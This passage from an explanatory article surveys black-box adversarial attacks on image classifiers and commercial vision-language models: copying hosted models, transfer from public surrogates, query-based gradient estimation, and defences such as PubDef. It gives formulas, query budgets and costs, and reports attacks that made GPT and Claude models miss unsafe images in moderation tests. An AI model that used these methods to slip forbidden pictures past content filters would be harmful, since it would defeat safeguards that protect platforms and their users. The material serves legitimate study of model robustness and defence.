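3. Train a surrogate model on the labelled pictures.
4. Make a new picture from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step in the direction given by the surrogate's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input.
5. Add the new pictures to the set, which doubles its size, and return to step 2.
6. After several rounds, make adversarial examples on the surrogate and send them to the target.

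If the target gives picture x the label O(x), the new picture in step 4 is

x + λ · sign(J(x)[O(x)]).

J(x)[O(x)] is the row of the Jacobian for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The method aims to query the model where its output is changing, because labels there give the most information about the boundaries between classes. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing new pictures by adding random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from the resulting labels.

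They first attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models for its customers. They started one surrogate from 150 digits in a standard collection and another from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. Doubling each set six times takes 9,600 queries for the first (150 × 2⁶) and 6,400 for the second (100 × 2⁶). The surrogates were only 81% and 67% accurate, but the adversarial examples made on them worked well. All the rates below are for the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

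| Service | Surrogate | Queries | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, standard seeds | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network, hand-drawn seeds | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | Logistic regression, refined method | 2,000 | 97.72% |

In the refined method, the set doubles for only the first three rounds. Each later round makes new pictures from only 400 randomly chosen ones, so six rounds need 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. The method also sometimes reverses the direction of the step.

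The researchers attacked only classifiers that each service had trained for them on digits they uploaded from their own accounts. This was still a fair blind test, because the services didn't let them see or choose the weights. MetaMind, for example, took 36 hours and returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy and no description of its design. But the models were small and the task was easy. Amazon's was a logistic regression, which is about the easiest kind of model to copy. The Amazon and Google classifiers got about 8% of digits wrong without any attack, so the misclassification rates slightly overstate the perturbation's effect. A budget of 0.3 also allows a change of 76 steps on the 255-step scale, which people would notice at once in most photographs.

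The experiment also did not test the large image-recognition services that Amazon and Google sell ready-made. Ilyas and colleagues stress that the Google product in this study, which trained models on customers' data, was not Google Cloud Vision. The method may also require many queries on harder tasks. Papernot and colleagues tried it on a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, which they ran themselves, and fooled it 64% to 69% of the time. By their formula, six rounds from 1,000 seeds take 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 pictures in the target's own training set.

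Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need the target's own gradients. They tested a defence called defensive distillation, which flattens the gradients near the training data. It stopped attacks computed directly on the protected model, but not attacks computed on a surrogate with normal gradients. Adversarial training did better. When they trained a local target against changes of up to 0.15, examples made on a surrogate with changes of up to 0.3 still fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained it against changes of up to 0.3, the rate fell to 1.31%. This is good evidence, at least for digits, that changing how a model responds to altered inputs can protect it where hiding its gradients does not.

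### Copying hosted models since then

Later researchers have copied models that companies sell. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the attack cheaper. They first trained the surrogate on unlabelled pictures from the internet, so that it could tell different pictures apart before they paid for any labels. They then queried the service about the pictures on which the surrogate was least certain. After 1,800 queries, costing $2.16, their copy agreed with Clarifai's filter for sexual images 95.1% of the time.

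That filter has only two possible outputs, so random guessing would match it about half the time. Copies of Clarifai's five-category moderation model reached 85% agreement. The method did much worse on two models that the researchers had trained on Microsoft's Azure platform. Agreement reached 50% on a model that classified 17 kinds of flower, after 1,500 queries, and 47% on one that classified 43 kinds of traffic sign, after 4,000 queries, even though the attacker had the traffic-sign model's own training pictures.

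Zhao and colleagues also made adversarial examples on their copies, but tested them only on models they ran themselves. With 2,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.06, they fooled a local classifier of small photographs 82.7% of the time. In separate experiments, they showed that an outsider can cheaply copy a commercial filter's ordinary decisions and that copies can help in an attack. They did not show that examples made on their copy of Clarifai's filter would fool Clarifai's own filter.

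The study of translation services did test this last step. Examples made on copies fooled the production systems at modest rates, such as 23% for one kind of targeted attack on Systran. Against Google's translator, examples made on an independently trained model worked 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those made on a copy. Copying the target helped, but most attempts still failed.

Attackers may not need much data. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses an image generator to produce the training pictures, so the attacker needs no real ones and makes fewer queries. Hiding the weights also does little when the operator has barely changed a public model, because attackers can download the original instead of training a copy. *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) describes how to identify, in fewer than 20 queries, which of 27 public models a service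 is running, from its response times and its particular mistakes on adversarial examples.

Operators can try to catch people who are copying a model. *D-ADD* (2025) proposes comparing the pictures each account sends with the model's training data, since a copier's queries tend to look different. The paper describes earlier defences as too weak and too demanding for practical use. Papernot and colleagues had already suggested that attackers could split their queries among several accounts. *D-ADD* also acknowledges that an attacker with enough data like the target's can train a comparable model without copying, so there would be no suspicious queries.

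### A guarantee of success

All these attacks can fail, but *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) offers a proof that its attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds. The attacker starts with 10,000 random pictures, keeps the 299 closest to the picture they want to alter, and gets the target model's labels for all 300, including the original. The attacker then trains a small surrogate model on these labels and uses its gradients to find an adversarial example. If the example fools only the surrogate, the attacker adds it to the training data with the target's label, retrains the surrogate, and searches a smaller region around the failed example.

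Suppose that the surrogate gives every picture it has learned the right label by a margin of at least m, defined as half the gap between the highest score and the next. Let γ be the fastest rate at which its scores can change as the picture changes. Within a distance of m/γ from any learned picture, the surrogate's label therefore can't change. The search region shrinks by a factor t each round, so after k rounds two successive examples are that close together once

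tᵏε ≤ m/γ,

where ε is the perturbation budget. At that point the surrogate must give the new example the same label as the previous one. It has learned the target's label for the previous one, and it gets the new one wrong, because the attack on it succeeded. So the target must have got the previous example wrong too, and the attacker already has what they wanted.

The proof assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the target labels every picture in the region correctly, this assumption must eventually fail, because the surrogate learns the correct label for each failed example, and once the region is small enough, the surrogate can't make a mistake anywhere inside it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a target that is robust around the picture. Chistyakova and Pautov leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

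The guarantee also probably doesn't explain their results. They set t to 0.99 and ε to 0.125, and allowed 500 queries in the main experiments. They used the first 300 for the initial labels, which left at most 200 rounds. Putting k = 200 into the condition gives an m/γ of at least 0.0167, or about 4/255, so the proof applies within the query limit only if no change smaller than that to the original picture could fool the surrogate. Even models trained for robustness often fail against changes of that size on ImageNet, and this surrogate had no such training.

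In practice the attack still worked on all 100 ImageNet pictures for both targets, using only labels and about 488 queries each. Several older query attacks also succeeded every time on one of the targets, but with larger changes. For that target, the largest change to any value averaged 0.153, or about 39 steps out of 255. This exceeds the stated budget of 0.125, so some of the examples seem to lie outside the region the guarantee covers.

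Chistyakova and Pautov ran both targets themselves, and their attack could fail against a commercial service. The target has to return a label for every query, stay the same throughout the attack, receive the attacker's pictures unaltered, and tolerate a long run of near-identical pictures from one customer. A website that bans people for uploading forbidden pictures would not meet these conditions, but a moderation service that sells access to developers might. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 500 queries would cost about $1.20.

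### Testing attacks on real systems

Some researchers accept that black-box attacks are a real danger but think the field has studied the wrong versions. Gilmer and colleagues, whose doubts about tiny perturbations appeared in the sceptics' case, are among them. They suggest that researchers should start with a particular product and ask what its attackers can do. Some attackers, like the harasser, have to preserve the content of a given picture. A spammer can design a picture from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement, and someone unlocking a stolen phone can show it anything.

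One attack drew a line across a handwritten digit at a random angle, instead of computing a faint perturbation. It was tested on the strongest defence then available for such digits, which had withstood many white-box attacks within a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attack used no weights, training data or knowledge of the architecture, and it needed a median of six queries to find a mistake. A person could still read the digit. So even if an operator uses a robust model and keeps its weights secret, someone with only a drawing program could still fool it.

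Gilmer and colleagues also think limited access can be a reasonable assumption when the system enforces it. For example, a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a pornographic picture. They also reproduce a comparison in which a robust image classifier is worth using only if it faces attacks at least 7.1% of the time.

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, made a similar case in a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*. He argued that researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems. He judged attacks by whether they contained new ideas, targeted a real system and had a realistic threat model. The experiments above meet this standard only in part. Papernot and colleagues used real services but attacked models made for the purpose, while Chistyakova and Pautov used no commercial service.

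Carlini's own suggestions included content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. An attacker targeting a content filter would have a limited number of queries and wouldn't know the architecture or how the service processes a picture before passing it to the model. Malware detectors would be harder still to attack, because the attacker would get almost no answers and wouldn't know which features of a file the detector examines. The usual perturbation budgets would also be irrelevant, since a malicious program has to keep working but doesn't have to look like the original.

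## Whether examples made on public models fool hidden ones

A transfer attack works when a change that fools the surrogate also moves the target's score in the direction the attacker wants. The two models don't have to respond to the change in closely similar ways, because a picture contains so many colour values that even a slight similarity can add up to a large effect.

### Two linear filters

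Suppose that an attacker holds a linear filter with weights v₁ to vₙ and wants to get a violent picture past a hidden linear filter with weights w₁ to wₙ. They attack their own filter as in the earlier example, moving each value by ε against the sign of its weight vᵢ. The hidden filter's score then changes by

−ε(w₁ sign(v₁) + … + wₙ sign(vₙ)).

Wherever the two weights have the same sign, the hidden score falls by ε|wᵢ|. Wherever the signs differ, it rises by ε|wᵢ|. If all the hidden weights have the same size and the signs agree on a share q of the values, the score falls by

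(2q − 1) ε‖w‖₁.

A white-box attack would have lowered it by the full ε‖w‖₁. If the signs agree half the time, as they would by chance, the pushes cancel. If they agree 55% of the time, the attacker still gets a tenth of the full effect. (When the weights differ in size, the formula still holds if q is the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the agreeing values.)

A tenth of the white-box effect is often enough. In the earlier example, the violent picture scored 3, and a white-box attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered the score by 5.9. With 55% agreement, the score drops by a tenth of that, 0.59, for each 1/255 of budget, so the attacker needs a budget of 6/255 to get the picture through. At 16/255, a common budget in recent work on transfer, 51.6% agreement would be enough.

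These shares are close to 50%, but too high to be explained by chance. If the signs of 150,528 pairs of weights were unrelated, the share that agreed would almost always fall between 49.6% and 50.4%. So even 51.6% agreement means that something has pushed the two sets of weights in the same direction.

This arithmetic helps explain a puzzling result in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), an early study of large image classifiers. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of several networks using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosines were close to 0, yet examples made on one network often fooled the others. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to adversarial changes lining up closely with the weights of different models,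 but Liu and colleagues concluded that this was not true of ImageNet models.

Two models' gradients may not need to be closely aligned for an example that fools one to fool the other. For two linear filters whose weights all have the same size, the cosine of the angle between them is exactly 2q − 1, where q is the share of weights whose signs match. If 55% of the signs match, the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues don't make this argument, and it is only a rough guide, because a deep network's gradient changes as the picture changes.

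### Five networks and a hundred photographs

Liu and colleagues downloaded five networks already trained on ImageNet. Three were ResNets of different sizes, and the other two, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, had different designs. They chose 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly and picked a target label for each, far in meaning from the correct one. They then made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the other four.

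Next they made examples on four networks at once and tried them on the fifth. If Jᵢ(x′)ₜ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label t, the attacker looks for a picture x′ that maximises

log(α₁J₁(x′)ₜ + α₂J₂(x′)ₜ + α₃J₃(x′)ₜ + α₄J₄(x′)ₜ),

where the α's are equal weights that add up to 1. The table gives the range of success rates on networks that the attacker had not used.

| Goal | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
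|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 61–95% | 94–100% |
| The chosen label | 0–4% | 11–46% |

Untargeted examples transferred easily, even between networks with different designs. Those made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than those made on either of the larger ResNets. Targeted examples, which aim for a chosen label, always worked on the network they were made on but almost never on another, and larger changes did not help them transfer. Random noise never produced the chosen label.

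A small calculation suggests why several surrogates help. Suppose that the gradients of any two models have cosine ρ, and that the attacker moves along the average gradient of k surrogates. The cosine between that average and the target's gradient is

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging several surrogates keeps what they have in common and cancels much of what is peculiar to each. If the similarity ρ between any two models is 0.1, one surrogate has a similarity of 0.1 to the target, the average of four has 0.18, and no number of them can exceed 0.32. Each added surrogate helps less, and the benefit depends on the target resembling the surrogates as much as they resemble each other.

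The changes in these experiments were large. The root-mean-square change to a colour value was about 23 steps out of 255 with one surrogate. With four surrogates, it was about 17 for untargeted examples and 30 for targeted ones. When Liu and colleagues made changes of less than 2 steps, the examples fooled the surrogate but did not transfer well.

### Clarifai

Liu and colleagues also sent their pictures to Clarifai's commercial image-recognition service. They had built the examples without using the service's answers, and they did not know its training data or type of model. Its labels differed from ImageNet's. The service labelled all 100 original photographs sensibly, but most of the untargeted examples fooled it.

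Liu and colleagues made targeted examples on four surrogate models. The hidden model gave 76% of them labels unrelated to the original picture, and 18% got labels close in meaning to the target. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. In one success, a picture of a pug, altered so that the surrogates would label it a sea lion, got labels such as "sea seal" and "ocean". The percentages are approximate because the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close enough.

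Sceptics cite the 18%, which matters for an attacker who needs one particular answer. The 76% is more relevant to someone hiding a violent picture, who only needs the service to stop recognising it. However, the pictures behind the 76% had the largest changes in the study, and a website's users might well have noticed.

### Why models share weaknesses

Liu and colleagues partly explained transfer by comparing models' decision boundaries, where a model's answer changes from one label to another. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, then mapped where each of the five networks still labelled it correctly. The five regions nearly coincided. All were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so a change that took the picture out of VGG-16's region tended to take it out of the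 others too. The three ResNets also made the same first mistake, labelling the fish an orange.

The map also helps explain the failures. Across the whole map, each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so a single step along a gradient will rarely reach a label chosen in advance. VGG-16's region also had a small hole where a slight change fooled VGG-16 but no other network. An attacker who stops at the first success on the surrogate may land in a similar hole and get an example that fools only the surrogate.

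But this was one photograph, and the map doesn't explain why the boundaries line up. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose a cause. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

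E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over pictures. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The shape of a cat's ears might be a useful and robust feature for recognizing cats. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats might be useful but not robust, because an attacker can reverse it with a change that nobody sees. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a model learns both kinds of feature. If two models learn similar non-robust features, reversing them will fool both models.

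Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help with classification. They took training pictures, chose a new label for each at random, and added a small adversarial change so that an ordinary model gave the new label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it was good at labelling unaltered ones. It could only have learned this from the adversarial changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

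Keeping the weights secret may not protect an operator's model, because the patterns it learns are in photographs that anyone can collect. Somebody who trains another model on similar photographs may learn the same patterns without seeing the operator's model.

The theory does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher built adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were much less useful to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one style of training. If so, an operator who trains a model in an unusual way might get some protection.

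*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and uses this entanglement to make targeted examples that transfer well. If so, an attacker should do better by targeting what a picture appears to show, as recent attacks on commercial models do, than by exploiting the quirks of one classifier.

### Commercial models that read images

Many commercial language models can now answer questions about pictures. These models have no fixed list of labels, so an attacker usually chooses a target picture, such as a market scene, and tries to make the model describe a different picture as if it were the target.

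The usual surrogates are open versions of CLIP, which consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training brings a picture's numbers close to those of its caption. If fₘ(x) is the list that surrogate m produces for picture x, the attacker changes x into x′ so as to maximise the average over the surrogates of

cos(fₘ(x′), fₘ(xₜ)),

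where xₜ is the second picture and no value changes by more than ε. At each step the attacker crops and resizes the pictures at random, so that the change doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. After a few hundred steps, the altered picture resembles the second one as far as the surrogates' numbers go. The attacker then hopes that the commercial model's own image network, whose weights are secret, reacts in the same way.

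Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, add several refinements. Their attack matches features from several late layers of each surrogate, where earlier attacks used only the last. It also pulls the picture towards a caption of the second picture and away from its own caption. During the search it randomly switches off parts of the surrogates, and it penalises changes that work much better on some surrogates than on others. Making each example took about four minutes on a single graphics card.

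Researchers altered 1,000 pictures and sent nothing to the target models until the pictures were finished. With three CLIP surrogates and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten models. On six of these models, the average was 47.7% at a budget of 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. At 16/255, the average for the six fell to 60.0% with the least effective single surrogate and rose only to 82.2% with four surrogates.

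The paper's results shorten some model names. "Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model. The results include Grok 4.3, but the list of model identifiers gives Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 is the only other model in the results from a large US company. The developers have since released newer models, and Nie and colleagues warn against applying one version's results to another.

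At least four of the ten models have public weights: Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. The attack did not use those weights, so comparing these models with the four US models is a rough check on whether secret weights make a model harder to fool by transfer. The average success rate was 81% for the US models and 77% for these four, so the models with secret weights were no harder to fool. The difference is too small, and the models too few, to suggest that secret weights make a model easier to fool.

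VISTA, the attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, matches features across eight open image networks and also chooses which parts of the picture to change most. It covers patches of the picture in grey, queries the open model Qwen3-VL about each version, and concentrates the changes where covering a patch alters the answers most. This takes 121 queries per picture, all to a copy of Qwen3-VL on the attacker's own machine. Without querying the target, VISTA's success rates ranged from 93% on GPT-5 to 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test used only 100 pairs of pictures, so the true rate for Claude could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 73%.

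These experiments address part of the sceptics' objection that researchers usually train the surrogate and the target on the same data. The attackers did not know the commercial models' training data. The surrogates had also been trained to match pictures with captions, while the targets answer questions in words.

### What counts as success

In both papers, the target model describes the altered picture and the second picture separately, and another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, while VISTA counts a score of 0.3 or higher. On the scale Nie and colleagues gave the rating model, scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean only the same general theme.

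*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports that the rates change a great deal as the threshold rises, for a version of VISTA that also queries the target.

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

At the 0.3 threshold, the judge's verdicts mostly matched human judgment. Three people who did not know those verdicts decided whether each of 300 answers from the version without queries matched the second picture. By majority vote, 77.7% did, compared with 79.3% according to the judge, and the majority and the judge agreed on 93.7% of individual answers. Several weaker attacks also scored only a few percent at this threshold, so the judge was not passing many unrelated descriptions. Success at 0.3 seems to mean that the model got the gist of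 the second picture, though it often missed the details. Without queries, GPT-5's descriptions contained at least one of three keywords for the second picture 88% of the time, but all three only 19% of the time.

Some successful attacks produce descriptions that mix the original image with the target. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. That result would be good enough for someone who wants to hide a boat, but not for someone who needs a convincing picture of a field.

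Rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Two papers tested an older attack called M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same budget. Nie and colleagues report that it succeeded 42.8% of the time at the stricter threshold, whereas *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports 9% at the looser one. The papers used different samples of pictures and may have used different surrogates, but neither paper explains the gap. They also disagree on which company's model is harder to fool. Claude was the most resistant of the three models in the VISTA tests, but Nie and colleagues fooled it slightly more often than GPT-5.4. There is good evidence that such attacks often work, but not of exactly how often or against which models.

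A budget of 16/255 lets each colour value change by up to about 6% of its range. The root-mean-square change was about 11 steps out of 255 for Nie and colleagues and 8 for VISTA, much less than the 30 in the targeted examples of 2016. But both papers measure visibility by formula, and neither reports asking people whether the pictures looked altered. Descriptions generated by some of the target models included the words distorted, surreal or digitally manipulated.

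Smaller perturbation budgets protect some models far more than others. At 8/255, the version of VISTA that queries the target still succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-5, but only 46% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%. Attackers who can tolerate slightly visible noise therefore succeed much more often, and most people uploading forbidden pictures probably can tolerate it.

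### Whether a wrong description does harm

A wrong description is often harmless. If someone alters their own photograph and a chatbot describes it wrongly, they have only wasted a few minutes of computing time. Harm is more likely when one person supplies the picture and another relies on the model's answer, as when a website uses the model to screen uploads.

Nie and colleagues tested this case. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection for testing image-safety classifiers, contained a particular kind of unsafe content (illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content). On unaltered pictures, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe content and Claude Opus 4.8 65.7%. After the attack, the rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. The models described some violent pictures as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen.

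This test is the closest match so far to the website's image filter, and it supports those who doubt that secrecy is enough. Success is also simpler to measure, because the model either reports the unsafe content or doesn't. However, the researchers asked general-purpose models to act as filters and did not test dedicated moderation products. The models also missed a quarter to a third of the unsafe pictures before anyone altered them, so many uploaders would not have needed the attack.

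The attack affected answers to specific questions as well as general descriptions. Across six models, average accuracy on questions about the original pictures fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Longer reasoning was not a reliable defence. GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's description 64% of the time without extra reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning. This would be expected if the damage occurs when the model converts the picture into numbers, because later reasoning would then start from the wrong scene.

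These attacks change how a model interprets a picture. Jailbreaks have a different goal, which is to make a model comply with forbidden requests, and those that transfer between language models raise separate questions.

### Training against public surrogates

Defenders have one advantage against attacks made on public models, because they can download the same models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) use this advantage in the defence they propose in *PubDef*. They assume that the operator hides the weights and has other measures against attacks that send many queries. They also assume that the attacker can use any public model for the same task but can't train a new one, perhaps because the data or expertise would cost more than the attack is worth.

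Ordinary adversarial training has to make new examples as the weights change. PubDef instead makes its examples on three or four public models before training starts, then trains the new model to label both these examples and the unaltered pictures correctly. Because PubDef makes the examples only once, 50 passes through the data take about half as much computing as adversarial training.

Sitawarin and colleagues first considered keeping four models, each trained to resist attacks from a different public model, and choosing among them at random. If the attacker and the defender both chose as well as possible, the defender would classify 73% of attacked pictures correctly. A single model trained against all four public models classified more than 90% correctly, whichever of the four the attack came from.

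They then tested PubDef against 264 attacks, which combined 24 public models with 11 ways of making transferable examples. For each defence, they reported accuracy against whichever attack worked best. On ImageNet, an undefended model was 80.4% accurate on ordinary pictures and 0% accurate under the best attack. An adversarially trained model scored 63.0% and 36.2%. PubDef did better on both, at 78.6% and 63.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was less than two points below the undefended model's.

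This changes the sceptics' calculation of whether robustness is worthwhile. Suppose that one input in 100 is an attack and that every attacker uses the best public-model attack. By the earlier method, adversarial training is worthwhile only if an error on an attacker's input is at least about 48 times as harmful as an ordinary error. For PubDef, the threshold is about 3 times.

PubDef also resisted attacks that were not used in its training. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 70.6% against the attacks it was trained on and 63.0% against the strongest of all 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, examples made on four public models at once worked no better than those made on the best single model. This differs from the results of Liu and colleagues, probably because PubDef had already been trained against the main kinds of public model.

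PubDef depends on secrecy, however. An attacker with the weights can reduce its accuracy to 0%. Attackers may also get round it if they train a private surrogate, perhaps on the service's own answers, or if their changes exceed the limit on each colour value. On CIFAR-10, a query attack with 1,000 attempts cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised this to between 76% and 80%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.5 to 7 points. Sitawarin and colleagues tested only classifiers with fixed labels, so it is unclear whether the approach would protect a model that describes pictures in words.

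### Robust models as surrogates

Publishing robust models may help attackers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network designs in *Defense That Attacks*. They made untargeted examples on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the larger models' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

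| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates gave the attacker a modest advantage against ordinary targets and a very large one against robust targets. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads models to rely on features that many models share. In their examples, a robust network's answer depended on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary network's depended more on feather texture and background. An attack on the robust network has to disturb the parts that other models also use. This fits the idea that attacks transfer best when they change what a picture appears to show.

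However, Awad and colleagues trained the robust targets only against changes of up to 2/255, then attacked them with changes eight times as large. A model trained against the larger changes might resist them better. The experiment also did not cover targeted attacks.

Even so, an operator who defends against public surrogates should not assume that attackers will use ordinary ones. Half of the 24 public models in the PubDef tests were robust in some way, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that the choice of surrogates used in training made a large difference. Accuracy under attack fell by 28.5 points when they left out the model trained to resist adversarial changes limited in total size, rather than in the largest change to any one pixel. It fell by 31.7 points when they left out the model trained to cope with image corruption such as blur and noise.

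## How a model's answers can stand in for its gradient

Training against public surrogates, as in PubDef, does little to stop an attacker who can query the model. Such an attacker uses the target model's own answers to work out which way to change each pixel, so the number of queries needed depends heavily on how much information each answer contains. In laboratory experiments, the number has ranged from one to several million.

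### One colour value at a time

The most direct method needs a service that returns a score for every label. Let f(x) be whatever the attacker wants to raise, such as the score of the target label. The attacker raises one colour value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two scores:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h.

Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, h is a small step, and gᵢ is the i-th entry of the gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) sets h to 0.0001, so small that rounding the input to an 8-bit picture would erase the change.

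The main target was Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose inputs have 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Estimating one gradient takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

Chen and colleagues therefore estimated only 128 entries of the gradient at a time and updated the corresponding values straight away. They also reduced the search to 3,072 values by looking for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging it to cover the picture. For harder pictures, they moved on to finer patterns and concentrated on the regions where the pattern had already changed most.

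In untargeted attacks on 150 photographs, ZOO succeeded 88.9% of the time with at most 384,000 queries per picture. For a targeted attack, the researchers chose a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make the network label it a grand piano. They first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, when the network gave "grand piano" a probability of just over 0.6%, enough to rank it first among 1,000 labels. A service that omits labels below 50% confidence would have returned no label for this picture, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to hide the bagel but not for one who needed the piano label.

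ZOO was more reliable than attacking through a surrogate. On CIFAR-10, it made the target model output the chosen label 96.8% of the time. Examples made on a surrogate trained by the method of Papernot and colleagues did so at most 11.5% of the time, even though the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues reduced the number of queries by changing all the values at once. They draw a random direction u, with one entry for each colour value, and query the model a small distance σ along it and the same distance the other way. If g is the gradient and σ is small, the difference between the two scores is about 2σ(g·u), where g·u = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … is the slope in direction u. Dividing by 2σ leaves the slope, and multiplying by u turns it back into a list with one entry per colour value:

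ĝ = average over u of (f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)) u / 2σ.

The i-th entry of (g·u)u is gᵢuᵢ² plus a term gⱼuⱼuᵢ for every other value j. The entries of u are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so uᵢ² averages 1 and uⱼuᵢ averages 0. The average over many directions therefore approaches gᵢ.

For example, suppose a model with two inputs computes f = 0.6 + 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂, whose gradient is (0.3, −0.2). The attacker starts at x = (0.5, 0.5), where f is 0.65. With σ = 0.1 and the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the model returns the following answers.

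| Direction u | f(x + 0.1u) | f(x − 0.1u) | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (1, −1) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) |

The average of the last column is (0.3, −0.2), which equals the gradient exactly because f is linear and the errors from these two directions cancel. If both draws had been (1, 1), the estimate would have been (0.1, 0.1), which has the wrong sign for the second input.

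The attacker then takes a step of projected gradient descent, using the estimate in place of the gradient:

x ← clip(x + η · sign(ĝ)).

The step size η was 0.01, and "clip" brings every value back within ε of the original picture. In the example, one step moves x to (0.51, 0.49) and raises f from 0.65 to 0.655.

The example saves no queries, because measuring the two inputs one at a time would also have taken four. Large pictures do allow a saving, because the attacker can try far fewer directions than there are colour values. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate on Inception-v3, about a ten-thousandth of the number a full gradient would take.

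An estimate made from so few queries is nearly all noise. Its cosine with the true gradient is roughly √(n/d), where n is the number of directions and d the number of colour values. With 25 directions and 268,203 values, that is about 0.01. But the attack draws new directions at each step, so the errors tend to cancel while the useful part adds up. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the sum of 231 such estimates would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it, slightly better than the 0.1 that was often enough for a transfer attack in the example of two linear filters.

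### When the service shows only its top label

If a service returns only its highest-scoring labels, the original picture gives a targeted attacker no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting at the other end, with a picture that the service already gives the target label. To make skiers pass for a dog, they begin with a photograph of a dog and alternate two steps:

1. Move every colour value closer to the skiing picture, as far as possible without losing "dog" from the returned labels.
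2. Use random directions to estimate the gradient of the "dog" score, and change the picture to raise that score within the new limit.

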